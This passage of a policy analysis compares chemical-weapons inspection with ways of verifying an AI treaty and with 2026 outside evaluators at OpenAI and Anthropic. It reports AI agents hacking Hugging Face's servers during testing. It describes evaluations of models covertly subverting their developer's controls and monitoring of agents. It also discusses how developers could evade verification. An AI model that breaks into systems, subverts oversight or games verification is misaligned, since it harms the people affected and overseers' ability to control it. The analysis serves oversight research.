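Another explanation is that making a formal accusation is too risky. The accuser must supply information that may expose a spy or an intelligence method, and the accused may retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser's own sites. After the inspection, the Council also considers whether the accuser abused its right to request one and, if so, whether it should pay part of the cost. A less confrontational option is to ask the other state to explain a suspicious activity, which it must do within ten days. If the answer is inadequate, the Council can have a group of experts examine the matter.

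The OPCW has generally preferred these gentler methods for lesser failures. At the end of 1999, states had still not submitted almost a third of the initial declarations they owed. Trapp explains that the OPCW treated many such cases as "implementation deficiencies" and offered help, to avoid the hostility that an accusation of non-compliance would cause.

A potential accuser may also fear an inconclusive result. Tucker thinks inspectors are more likely to find a pattern of anomalies than a "smoking gun" such as filled munitions. A guilty government would have several days to prepare and the right to cover equipment, so inspectors might prove nothing, and the government might then present their report as an acquittal. The first case would also influence later ones.

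Practical problems make a challenge inspection more likely to fail. At a 2002 workshop, 28 experts worked through a fictional challenge inspection of a 700-acre chemical complex. In the scenario, the OPCW needed to send 30 inspectors, but only two airlines flew there daily, each with room for ten passengers per flight. The OPCW also had no separate budget for the visit, so it would have had to cut back routine inspections.

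The American and Cuban accusations make it hard to believe that deterrence is the whole explanation, but they don't show whether the accusers feared the political consequences or an unconvincing result. The Syrian case is a little more informative. A US-led coalition bombed Syrian sites on 14 April 2018, a week after the attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested a challenge inspection instead. Governments prepared to bomb Syria were willing to accuse it, so reluctance to accuse cannot explain their choice. They may have doubted that an inspection would settle anything, or preferred other methods. Bertha (2021), in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes how states have turned to ad hoc investigations outside the system the drafters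 planned.

This is a poor precedent for any AI treaty that would rely on accusations to find undeclared data centres. Al Ramiah and colleagues, for example, would let states request challenge inspections of facilities suspected of exceeding a limit on computation. Their proposal also includes chip monitoring and cloud providers' usage logs. These might give an accuser better evidence than most governments have had about a secret chemical plant, but they would not remove the fear of retaliation.

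### Triggers that need no accuser

Under the Uppsala University (2026) proposal, anomalies found by a monitoring network would trigger challenge inspections automatically, so no government would have to reveal its intelligence or quarrel with a violator's patron. An inspection prompted by an unusual meter reading would also be less insulting than one prompted by an accusation.

An international body would be the natural choice to run such inspections. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* found that institutions carry out 9 of the 13 challenge-type mechanisms in the arms control treaties it studied, but only 21% of all mechanisms. Thirteen is a small number, and the figures describe what the treaties provide for, not how often the mechanisms have been used.

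False alarms would be a serious problem. If the network monitored 200 large data centres and wrongly flagged each of them in 1% of months, it would produce 24 false alarms a year. If there were also one real violation a year and the network caught it 90% of the time, only about one alarm in 28 would be genuine. This might help diplomatically, since an alarm would no longer imply guilt, but innocent companies would together receive 24 intrusive visits a year. If the parties raised the threshold to spare them, a cheat who knew the threshold could stay just below it.

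An automatic trigger also cannot force a violator to admit inspectors, and the violator's patron could still protect it from the consequences of refusing. Even if inspectors got in, the trigger would not help them recognise a violation. Schwab, in *Arms Control Trigger Mechanisms*, describes AI as geographically concentrated but lacking "adequate physical inspectability". Concentration would help the network find a suspicious site, but inspectors would still need a way to tell from the computers what had happened there.

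### Managed access when the computers are the plant

Several managed-access techniques used in chemical inspections involve covering computers or switching them off. Inspectors at an AI company would need to examine the computers, so these techniques would defeat the purpose of the visit. An AI treaty would have to let inspectors learn something from the machines without seeing everything on them.

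The simplest method is to provide a terminal on the premises. Inspectors would read selected logs or code on a company computer with no outside connection, in a room where they could not use their own devices. The company would decide which irrelevant files to remove beforehand, much like removing sensitive papers from an office. This method uses ordinary technology and prevents copying, but inspectors can remember what they read.

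A stricter method would give inspectors only the answers to agreed questions, such as whether the run exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The parties would have to fix the questions in advance, because an inspector who could keep changing the threshold could halve the range of possible totals with each answer. After ten answers, the inspector would know the total to within about a thousandth of the original range.

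In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) warns that even answers to fixed questions may, over time, show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when an analyst combines them with satellite images and data on hiring and power use. A government would also have to consider what future AI systems might infer from the stored answers. He therefore calls for "filterability", meaning that the inspected party should be able to check what a monitoring system collected, kept and disclosed. He cites work that reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but says it does not show that a whole system could withstand a hostile state.

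Inspectors use random selection to choose rooms in a chemical plant, and it would also suit spot checks that repeat the training between two checkpoints. Suppose a developer divided a run into 1,000 such stretches and hid forbidden training in 20 of them. Inspectors who repeated 50 stretches would have about a 64% chance of choosing at least one of the 20. For a 95% chance, they would need to repeat roughly 140.

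Repeating 50 of 1,000 stretches of a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or about two weeks on 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. Both governments would have to trust those chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists building such trusted clusters as work still to be done, along with developing tests to detect code and data designed to fool a partial rerun.

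Cryptographic proofs might let inspectors check a computation without seeing the model or the data. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true while revealing nothing else about it. A developer could, in principle, prove that a particular program produced a particular model within the agreed limit. Daley accepts that a well-specified proof can limit what its transcript discloses. But the proof covers only the computation that the developer chose to prove something about, not work on another cluster, so the inspectorate would still have to account for the remaining chips.

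A more speculative option is to use an AI system as the inspector and erase it afterwards. It could read every training task, message and log on a sealed computer, then choose one of three answers: compliant, not compliant or unable to tell. Erasing it would solve the problem of inspectors remembering secrets, which none of the rules for human inspectors can. The company would need to know that the system could not hide secrets in its output and that nothing survived the erasure. The inspectorate would need to know that the company had not altered the system, withheld records or planted text in them to mislead it. Two rival governments would also have to agree on who should build it, and each would worry that the other had trained it to favour one side.

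### What is ready and what is not

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* is a working paper based on a literature review and 18 expert interviews. It sets out six largely independent "layers" of verification for work that uses thousands of AI chips for months. Three rely on technology: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

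The working paper concludes that states would need relatively little preparation to set up the layers that rely on people. It is unclear how effective these layers would be, because that depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal or convincing they are. The technological layers could eventually provide stronger evidence, but states could probably get around them until researchers solve a long list of problems. Some chips already have useful security features. Insecure ones might need replacing, and each government would have to consider whether the other had tampered with the supply. The paper has not had formal peer review, and its optimistic conclusions about the later stages depend on equipment that nobody has built or tested against a hostile state.

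Baker was optimistic about what preparation could achieve for one narrow approach, in which states require chips for large training runs to have built-in verification mechanisms. He did not think chips could be used to check every important risk, because algorithms and data are harder to track.

None of these tools would show whether a model is dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and finds no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI before they happen. Research into how models work internally has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept. The verification tools address the easier question of whether a developer ran the computation it declared.

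### Human inspectors now or better tools first

Some advocates of an agreed slowdown think governments could verify it today with human inspectors alone. The United States and China would each place inspectors inside the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could enter offices and data centres, question employees and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything. Companies already collect much of this information for their own security. A team carrying out a forbidden training run would have to hide it from colleagues and from inspectors who could follow up any discrepancy.

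Inspectors with this much access could check promises that can't be checked by measuring power use, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research without human direction. They could not rule out a secret project elsewhere, so governments would also need to count chips and compare the total with the number in use at declared sites. A company and its government could also cheat together by falsifying the logs or moving the work before the inspectors looked.

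One objection is that such inspectors would see nearly every secret a company has. Advocates reply that foreign governments can already obtain most of these secrets, because employees change jobs, spies can recruit insiders and hackers can break in. If so, admitting inspectors would expose few additional secrets.

This reply is more convincing the more a rival could steal anyway. Suppose a developer's secrets were worth $10 billion to a rival that could get 80% of that value by theft. Admitting inspectors would expose at most another $2 billion. If theft would yield only 30%, that limit would rise to $7 billion. Outsiders have no good way to estimate the percentage. A developer can lower it by improving its security, but would still have to admit the inspectors. The reply is therefore weakest for the companies with the best security, which are also the ones a government would most want to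 protect.

The opposing view is that governments will not open these sites until privacy-preserving tools are ready. Daley stops short of that claim but explains why they might refuse. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections would have helped distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, but they would also have created opportunities for espionage. The two sides never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

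Daley expects AI negotiators to face a similar cycle. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves the other government less certain about compliance. Domestic opponents then use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying.

Daley gives two reasons to doubt that better tools would break this cycle. A system that is better at detecting a forbidden run may also be better at uncovering secrets from harmless data. And technical evidence alone cannot settle how much uncertainty a government should accept, so opponents of an agreement could always find another way to cheat that the tools did not rule out. Waiting for better tools could also take too long. Scientists spent two decades developing methods for monitoring a nuclear test ban. Daley wants governments and companies to begin joint tests now, in short cycles, and to measure what each system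 leaks as well as what it detects.

He also describes an arrangement that needs less access than resident inspectors would. Developers would declare large training runs in advance, and a joint secretariat would compare narrow records of chip use with other evidence. It would request managed access only when the evidence suggested a violation. This seems a better way to verify a ceiling on computation than letting a rival's inspectors read a company's messages and code, provided the records are hard to fake. Chip records would reveal much less about compliance with a ban on AI systems directing their own research, because permitted and forbidden research can use the same machines for the same number of hours. A government that wanted to verify such a ban soon would probably have to accept human inspectors, even though they would learn confidential information.

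## What AI companies now let outside evaluators see

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began letting outside researchers into their offices and internal systems to study how they train and supervise their models. These "embedded evaluators," as the companies call them, come from nonprofits and consultancies, not governments, and each company chose its own. Even so, they are the closest thing so far to observers in private AI companies, and the terms they work under show how much a leading developer will reveal voluntarily.

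### The September pledges

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing them. The attack increased the pressure for outside checks. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic pledged to embed evaluators in the company, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 September that OpenAI would follow. Altman promised the evaluators "employee-like access".

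Anthropic's plan, described in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, would let evaluators observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. METR, an American nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, proposed a more exact standard in October: evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. But companies also restrict what their own employees can see, so evaluators' access would depend on which employee the company uses for comparison.

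OpenAI also set out conditions in September, saying that evaluators should control their findings, but that the two sides should agree on scope and access before testing and that the company could protect sensitive information. Most later disagreements have been about how far a company can take these conditions before evaluators lose meaningful control of their findings.

### The summer visits to OpenAI

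Evaluators had worked inside both companies before the pledges. David Rein of METR spent three weeks testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. 4o4-ai's *Red teaming Anthropic's internal agent monitoring systems* reports that Anthropic gave him substantial access to the relevant systems and made staff available to answer questions throughout.

The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack came closer to an inspection, because it concerned something that had gone wrong. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, to carry it out, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), describe the terms they worked under in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

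The investigators had planned one two-day visit at the end of July. After they questioned how OpenAI had compiled its data and pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. They received a more complete set of records only on the third visit. By the end, they had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did, including their unedited reasoning. OpenAI staff answered questions and collected data that the investigators requested.

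OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry covered, 26 June to 13 July. The inquiry excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its planned remedies. The investigators could therefore work out what the agents had done, but not assess whether OpenAI's response was good enough. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments.

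Both sides agreed at the start that the investigators could publish a general description of their scope and terms. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. The two sides tried to find wording that would tell readers about each removal, and the investigators could say whether OpenAI had cut anything important that they had been unable to describe. They reported that it had not, apart from what they noted in the text. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 of these quotes on intellectual property grounds, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others.

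Three people working for six days make 18 inspector days, the OPCW's average for a Schedule 2 site in 2024, but an AI company has far more to read. If the three had spent eight hours a day on the premises doing nothing but reading transcripts, they would have had less than seven minutes for each, and every transcript was extremely long. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

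To their credit, the investigators disclose in a footnote that they knew a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this influenced their decisions while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their substantive claims. The same pressure would affect any evaluator who depends on the company for another invitation. An OPCW inspector has less reason to worry, since a plant owner who dislikes a report cannot keep the OPCW from coming back.

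A separate pilot was already under way when the Hugging Face inquiry began. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each had one researcher at OpenAI to test what deep access to its internal infrastructure might involve. CNA reports that the two could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the researchers used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

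The public learned much less from this pilot. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. This time, they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, although they said they expected more openness in future. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities*, they said they never intended the pilot to make OpenAI's monitoring system fully transparent to the public. The arrangement is reasonable for a company that wants to improve its safeguards, but it gives outsiders almost nothing to check.

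### Anthropic's arrangements with Faculty and METR

In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but said the two were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. Anthropic will pay for the work directly. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled standards for evaluators' access, reporting or funding, and it has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

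In October, Anthropic agreed to give six people from METR employee-level access and compared this to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside large banks. Security specialists quoted by Global Security Mag disagreed about how much this would achieve. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs thought it was better than nothing, but that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He also thought that examination teams at large banks are bigger, rotate their staff and follow procedures established over decades. A more basic difference is that bank examiners work for a public authority, and the bank cannot cancel the examination.

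Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and criteria, draw their own conclusions and decide what to publish. It reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work and build a relationship with the company. METR's recent unpaid review of Claude Opus 5.5 falls between these two arrangements, because Anthropic could review and edit the public summary but METR approved the final text.

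Anthropic understandably makes new evaluators earn the freedom to publish, since an inexperienced firm might misread a result or accidentally reveal a secret. But this puts the tightest restrictions on the evaluators Anthropic has worked with least, and a foreign government would probably trust those evaluators more.

### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, what they may receive depends on the needs of each assessment and can include checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with the responsible staff. OpenAI also linked the agreements to the White House Accord, a voluntary commitment that AI companies had signed in September.

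Apollo has published the fullest terms. It will send six people to work inside OpenAI for four months to study subversion, meaning attempts by a model to work covertly against its developer. They will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert controls.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use at OpenAI.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

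Much as OPCW inspectors do in a routine inspection, Apollo starts from statements about the company and checks them against records. But these statements are much harder to verify than a tonnage of chemicals, because three of them are claims that something did not happen, and an evaluator who finds no sign of it may have looked in the wrong place.

For the first stage, OpenAI will give Apollo selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data, test results and records of changes to training. Apollo will also be able to see the monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, and will get computing power to run its own tests. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims and particular models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, would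 create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

Apollo may interview only employees whom OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest names. If someone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo has independent proof. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a safety check for a week. Apollo can report this if the logs available to it show that it happened. If they don't, and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo cannot publish what she said, but it can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

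Apollo will publish two reports containing its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo considers its right to explain the terms and limits of its work essential to the agreement. Apollo still thinks a fully independent assessment would need employee-level access, including all relevant data and logs.

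Apollo's right to disclose limits on its access is the best feature of its terms. If a company withholds a log, readers may at least learn about it. But they cannot tell whether a security or intellectual property reason for withholding is genuine, because only OpenAI knows exactly what it withheld. OpenAI's promise not to hide unfavourable information is hard to enforce for the same reason.

The other three agreements are narrower or have a different purpose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces much of OpenAI's text on them:

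- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. It can sample checkpoints and training records and set its own priorities within the agreed limits. OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is smaller than METR had proposed. The two have also agreed in outline on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
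- **Transluce** will examine OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended, and suggest what is missing. Mother Jones reports that it can use only models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.
- **Goodfire** specialises in analysing how models work internally and will use its own software to monitor training runs and find faults. Its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

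Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work for OpenAI. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. An evaluator might refuse such an offer and do excellent work, but a rival government would want to know about the offer.

Critics thought OpenAI had retreated from Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow access, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, its internal messaging system. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, she explains that employees can point evaluators to things they have missed and that internal messages show what staff tell one another. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation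 has sued OpenAI, objected that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the evaluation teams and has set different terms for each organisation.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can request official statements about what they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was granting deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, which were also the most important for assessing safety claims. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with choosing credible evaluators when nobody had forced it to, but insists that the terms fall short of the pledge.

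Both sides are probably right about the facts. A team of six with source code, unreleased models and training data would see far more than outside testers usually do, but less than an employee working on the same questions, who could message a colleague without asking permission. Six people working for four months, at 220 days a year each, would spend about 440 inspector days at OpenAI, about a fifth of what the OPCW spent on all 200 of its industry inspections in 2024. Time on site therefore limits the evaluators less than control over where they can look.

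### Trade secrets and the right to publish

Reuters reported in October that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared the findings might reveal trade secrets. Its account of the talks relied mainly on anonymous sources. Two of them said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October, but one of the two said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

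Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions. OpenAI said it normally removes confidential information from reports and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions, but was not asking to approve the full text. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies commonly impose such terms on the firms they work with.

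The companies have a substantial case for limits on evaluators. Like treaty inspectors, evaluators could remember secrets and take them to a competitor. The negotiators therefore discussed having company staff watch embedded teams and preventing evaluators from working at two developers at once. Anthropic and OpenAI were also considering share offerings, which could make a leak even more costly. A company might reasonably add that its engineers will speak more openly to a visitor who cannot publish every unfinished thought.

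The industry also argues that outsiders cannot replace internal safety work. The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI developers, says that internal teams know their systems and development processes deeply, while outsiders contribute independence, specialised skills and a fresh perspective. On this view, a company gets the most from evaluators by giving them a defined problem and the material to solve it, whereas unlimited access would take up staff time and expose unrelated secrets. The argument works well if the aim is to make the company safer, but less well if the aim is to tell outsiders whether the company has kept a promise, because the company would then be defining a problem whose answer might embarrass it.

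To reconcile secrecy with credibility, Apollo Research proposes that an independent organisation review sensitive material and publish only its conclusion. The OPCW does much the same for chemical plants. The approach depends on readers trusting the reviewer, and it becomes harder when the evidence about a model's risk is itself a trade secret. A source with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this can lead to arguments and redactions.

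Apollo also argues that evaluators can spread their expertise across several developers, and a ban on working at two developers at once could limit this. METR has arrangements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If the ban applied only to individuals, METR could send different people to each company. If it applied to organisations, each developer would need its own evaluators, and there are few available.

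More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter in which evaluators ask, at a minimum, for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. They also think an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company it assesses. Accenture does not appear to meet that last condition at Anthropic. METR avoids the problem by taking no money for this work. However, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that companies have given it access and tokens, the units in which they sell use of their models.

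An evaluator that refuses payment from an AI company still depends on the company for access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not the company says so. An evaluator that can't get into a frontier developer has little to offer its donors, its staff or the public. A company can therefore put pressure on evaluators by deciding whom to invite next time.

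### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI parted ways with them for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

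The researchers reject this explanation. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property and called the firing "pretextual". The three wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang said the dismissals signaled to remaining staff that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside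 groups.

OpenAI's research leaders answered on 9 October in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* prints in full. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter described. They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and said that it forgives mistakes made in good faith. They praised the three researchers' work, agreed with their letter that companies across the industry must keep models monitorable, and promised that contracts with outside evaluators would follow. OpenAI signed such contracts in November.

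Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment cases private, and the researchers cannot easily prove that they did not share something. If OpenAI is right, people who worked with evaluators mishandled sensitive information, which is the risk companies fear in cooperating with outsiders. If the researchers are right, evaluators have lost some of the insiders most willing to help them. Either way, an employee who doesn't know what OpenAI allows them to share has good reason to tell the next evaluator as little as possible.

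OPCW inspectors may interview any employee at a chemical plant, with a government official present. At AI companies, the employer decides what employees may tell an evaluator and whether they have disclosed too much. A treaty that relied on interviews would have to define what employees could disclose and protect those who stayed within those limits.

### The evaluators' terms and the OPCW's

| | OPCW routine inspection of a private plant | Evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 |
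|---|---|---|
| Who selects the inspector? | The OPCW, from people whom the inspected state has not rejected | The company |
| Who pays? | The OPCW, from its member states' contributions; the owner bears the cost of hosting | METR takes no fee but accepts free use of models; Anthropic pays Accenture for Faculty's work |
| Who may refuse? | The state may reject inspectors in advance and object to questions, but must admit the team | The company may decline any visit, and OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on three grounds |
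| Who sees the full report? | The inspected state and OPCW staff who need it | The company; the public gets a redacted report or a summary |
| What follows a refusal? | Inspectors record it, and an unresolved uncertainty goes to the Executive Council | The evaluator may disclose it if the terms allow; no outside body has to act |

Outside evaluations of AI companies are at least as open as OPCW inspections. The OPCW keeps its inspection reports confidential, while Apollo will publish two reports and Wijk and colleagues published 91 pages. An evaluator who can read source code and an agent's private reasoning also sees more of a company's valuable work than an inspector who follows a pipe around the outside of a reactor.

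The OPCW's advantage is that a refusal has consequences outside the company, because other governments hear about doubts that the inspected state fails to resolve. If OpenAI withholds a log from Apollo, Apollo can at most publish that fact. Newspapers and customers may react, but nobody has a duty to find out what the log contained.

The two systems also handle payment differently. The plant owner does not hire the OPCW's inspectors and cannot replace them with more lenient ones. Anthropic could end its arrangement with Accenture, which would then lose the fee and perhaps some goodwill in its other business with Anthropic. METR's refusal of fees is a better model, but there may not be enough donors to fund resident teams at every frontier developer.

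### Feasibility and the doubts of a foreign government

The visits of 2026 show that outsiders can work inside a frontier developer without halting its operations. OpenAI received METR and Redwood during one of the most difficult periods in its history, invited them back twice and then signed agreements with four organisations. It is unlikely to have done so if it thought the first visits had exposed important secrets. Visitors worked under escort, on company devices that stayed in the building, and the company checked their text before publication. An international inspectorate could adopt the escorts and the device rule with little change.

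But these visits took place under favourable conditions, since OpenAI chose evaluators it already knew and none of them worked for a foreign government. The visits are also too few and too recent to show much about the risk of leaks, which may come to light years later, if ever. Most of OpenAI's November agreements seem to give narrower access than Altman had promised, which suggests that the company becomes less tolerant of outsiders as they get closer to what it values most. It might restrict an inspector from an international body much sooner.

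Even a perfect record would leave a rival government with two doubts, the first of which is about who chooses the training runs to inspect. Suppose a developer does 20 large training runs in a year and one of them breaks an agreement. An inspector who picks two runs at random has a 10% chance of including the forbidden one, but a dishonest developer who picks them would leave it out. Assessing the largest run, as METR did at OpenAI, is sensible because that run may well matter most, but a developer who knew this rule could do the forbidden training in its second largest run.

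The second doubt is whether an evaluator would report a violation if it found one. Suppose a Chinese official believes there is a 20% chance that an American developer is breaking a promise its government made. If she expects evaluators to find and publish half of all violations, a clean report should lower her estimate to about 11%. If she thinks the company would steer evaluators away from the evidence, or remove it from the report, so that only one violation in 20 became public, a clean report would lower her estimate only to about 19%. Even if the evaluators were completely honest, she would have no way of knowing it, and she would also wonder whether an American nonprofit would expose a violation that its own government wanted to keep quiet.

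American officials would have the same doubts about an evaluator chosen by a Chinese company, and none of the agreements signed in 2026 covers such an evaluator. A treaty could keep most of Apollo's terms, including the approved devices, the redactions and the statement of limits. But it would have to let an international body choose the inspectors and the training runs they examine, and let that body inform the other governments when a company withholds something. A company has little commercial reason to offer either to a foreign rival, so its government would have to require both.

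## How a state makes a private owner admit inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention binds only states, so each state must pass a law that binds the owners of chemical plants. Without that law, OPCW inspectors could arrive at a plant with a valid mandate and have no legal right to enter.

### From treaty to statute

In the United States, a treaty often has no effect on private owners until Congress passes a law to carry it out. The 2008 Supreme Court case *Medellín v. Texas* illustrates the problem. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States broke a treaty by failing to tell arrested Mexicans that they could contact their consulate, and President George W. Bush told state courts to review the cases. The Supreme Court held that neither the ruling nor the President's order bound Texas, because Congress had not turned the obligation into domestic law. The United States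 still owed Mexico a duty but had no legal means of making Texas perform it.

The Convention tries to prevent this by requiring each State Party to legislate. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 lets a minister sign an authorisation that gives inspectors the right to enter a site. The United States ratified the Convention in April 1997 but took longer to legislate. According to *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in Issues in Science and Technology, both houses of Congress passed an implementing bill, but it died because the Senate never voted on a rider that the House had attached just before a recess. The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* became law in October 1998. According to the Commerce Department's proposed detailed rules, *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, the Act authorises the government to demand declarations and access from private companies.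 The final rules came out in December 1999, 32 months after the Convention took effect.

A similar delay would cause more trouble in AI. If the computation needed for a given result falls to a third each year, it will fall to about a nineteenth in 32 months, so a treaty's threshold could be out of date before any company had to report. States could avoid this by agreeing that the treaty takes effect only once each of them has passed its law.

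A promise to admit inspectors can fail in three ways, which call for different responses from other governments.

| What goes wrong | American example | What other governments can do |
|---|---|---|
| The state will not act | The President refuses an inspection | Apply diplomatic pressure or stop admitting inspectors themselves |
| The state lacks the power | Congress had passed no implementing law before October 1998 | Insist on legislation before the treaty takes effect |
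| The company disobeys | An owner keeps the gate shut despite a court's warrant | Expect the state to use its courts and police |

Inspectors who are refused entry to a private site can't tell from outside whether the government lacks the legal power to admit them, is falsely claiming to lack it, or has quietly encouraged the company to resist. International law generally prevents a state from using its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty, so a rival can hold the state responsible in all three cases, but doing so does not get the inspectors in.

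### Consent or a warrant

Suppose the plant that makes 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year is in Ohio instead of Britain. The State Department, the American National Authority, should notify the owner within six hours of hearing from the OPCW. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security then asks whether the company consents, under *Part 716*, its rules for routine inspections. If the Bureau has no consent after four hours, it seeks an administrative warrant, a court order for a regulatory inspection rather than a criminal search. The OPCW need give only 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 plant, so the government may have about 38 hours left to get the warrant.

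The owner may withhold consent "for any reason or no reason", and doing so is not an offence. The government must then give a judge a sworn statement showing, among other things, that:

- the Convention is in force for the United States, and the plant is subject to routine inspection
- the OPCW chose the site by the Convention's procedures
- the plant has had no more than one routine inspection already that year
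- the inspection will cover specified areas and documents and end by a specified time.

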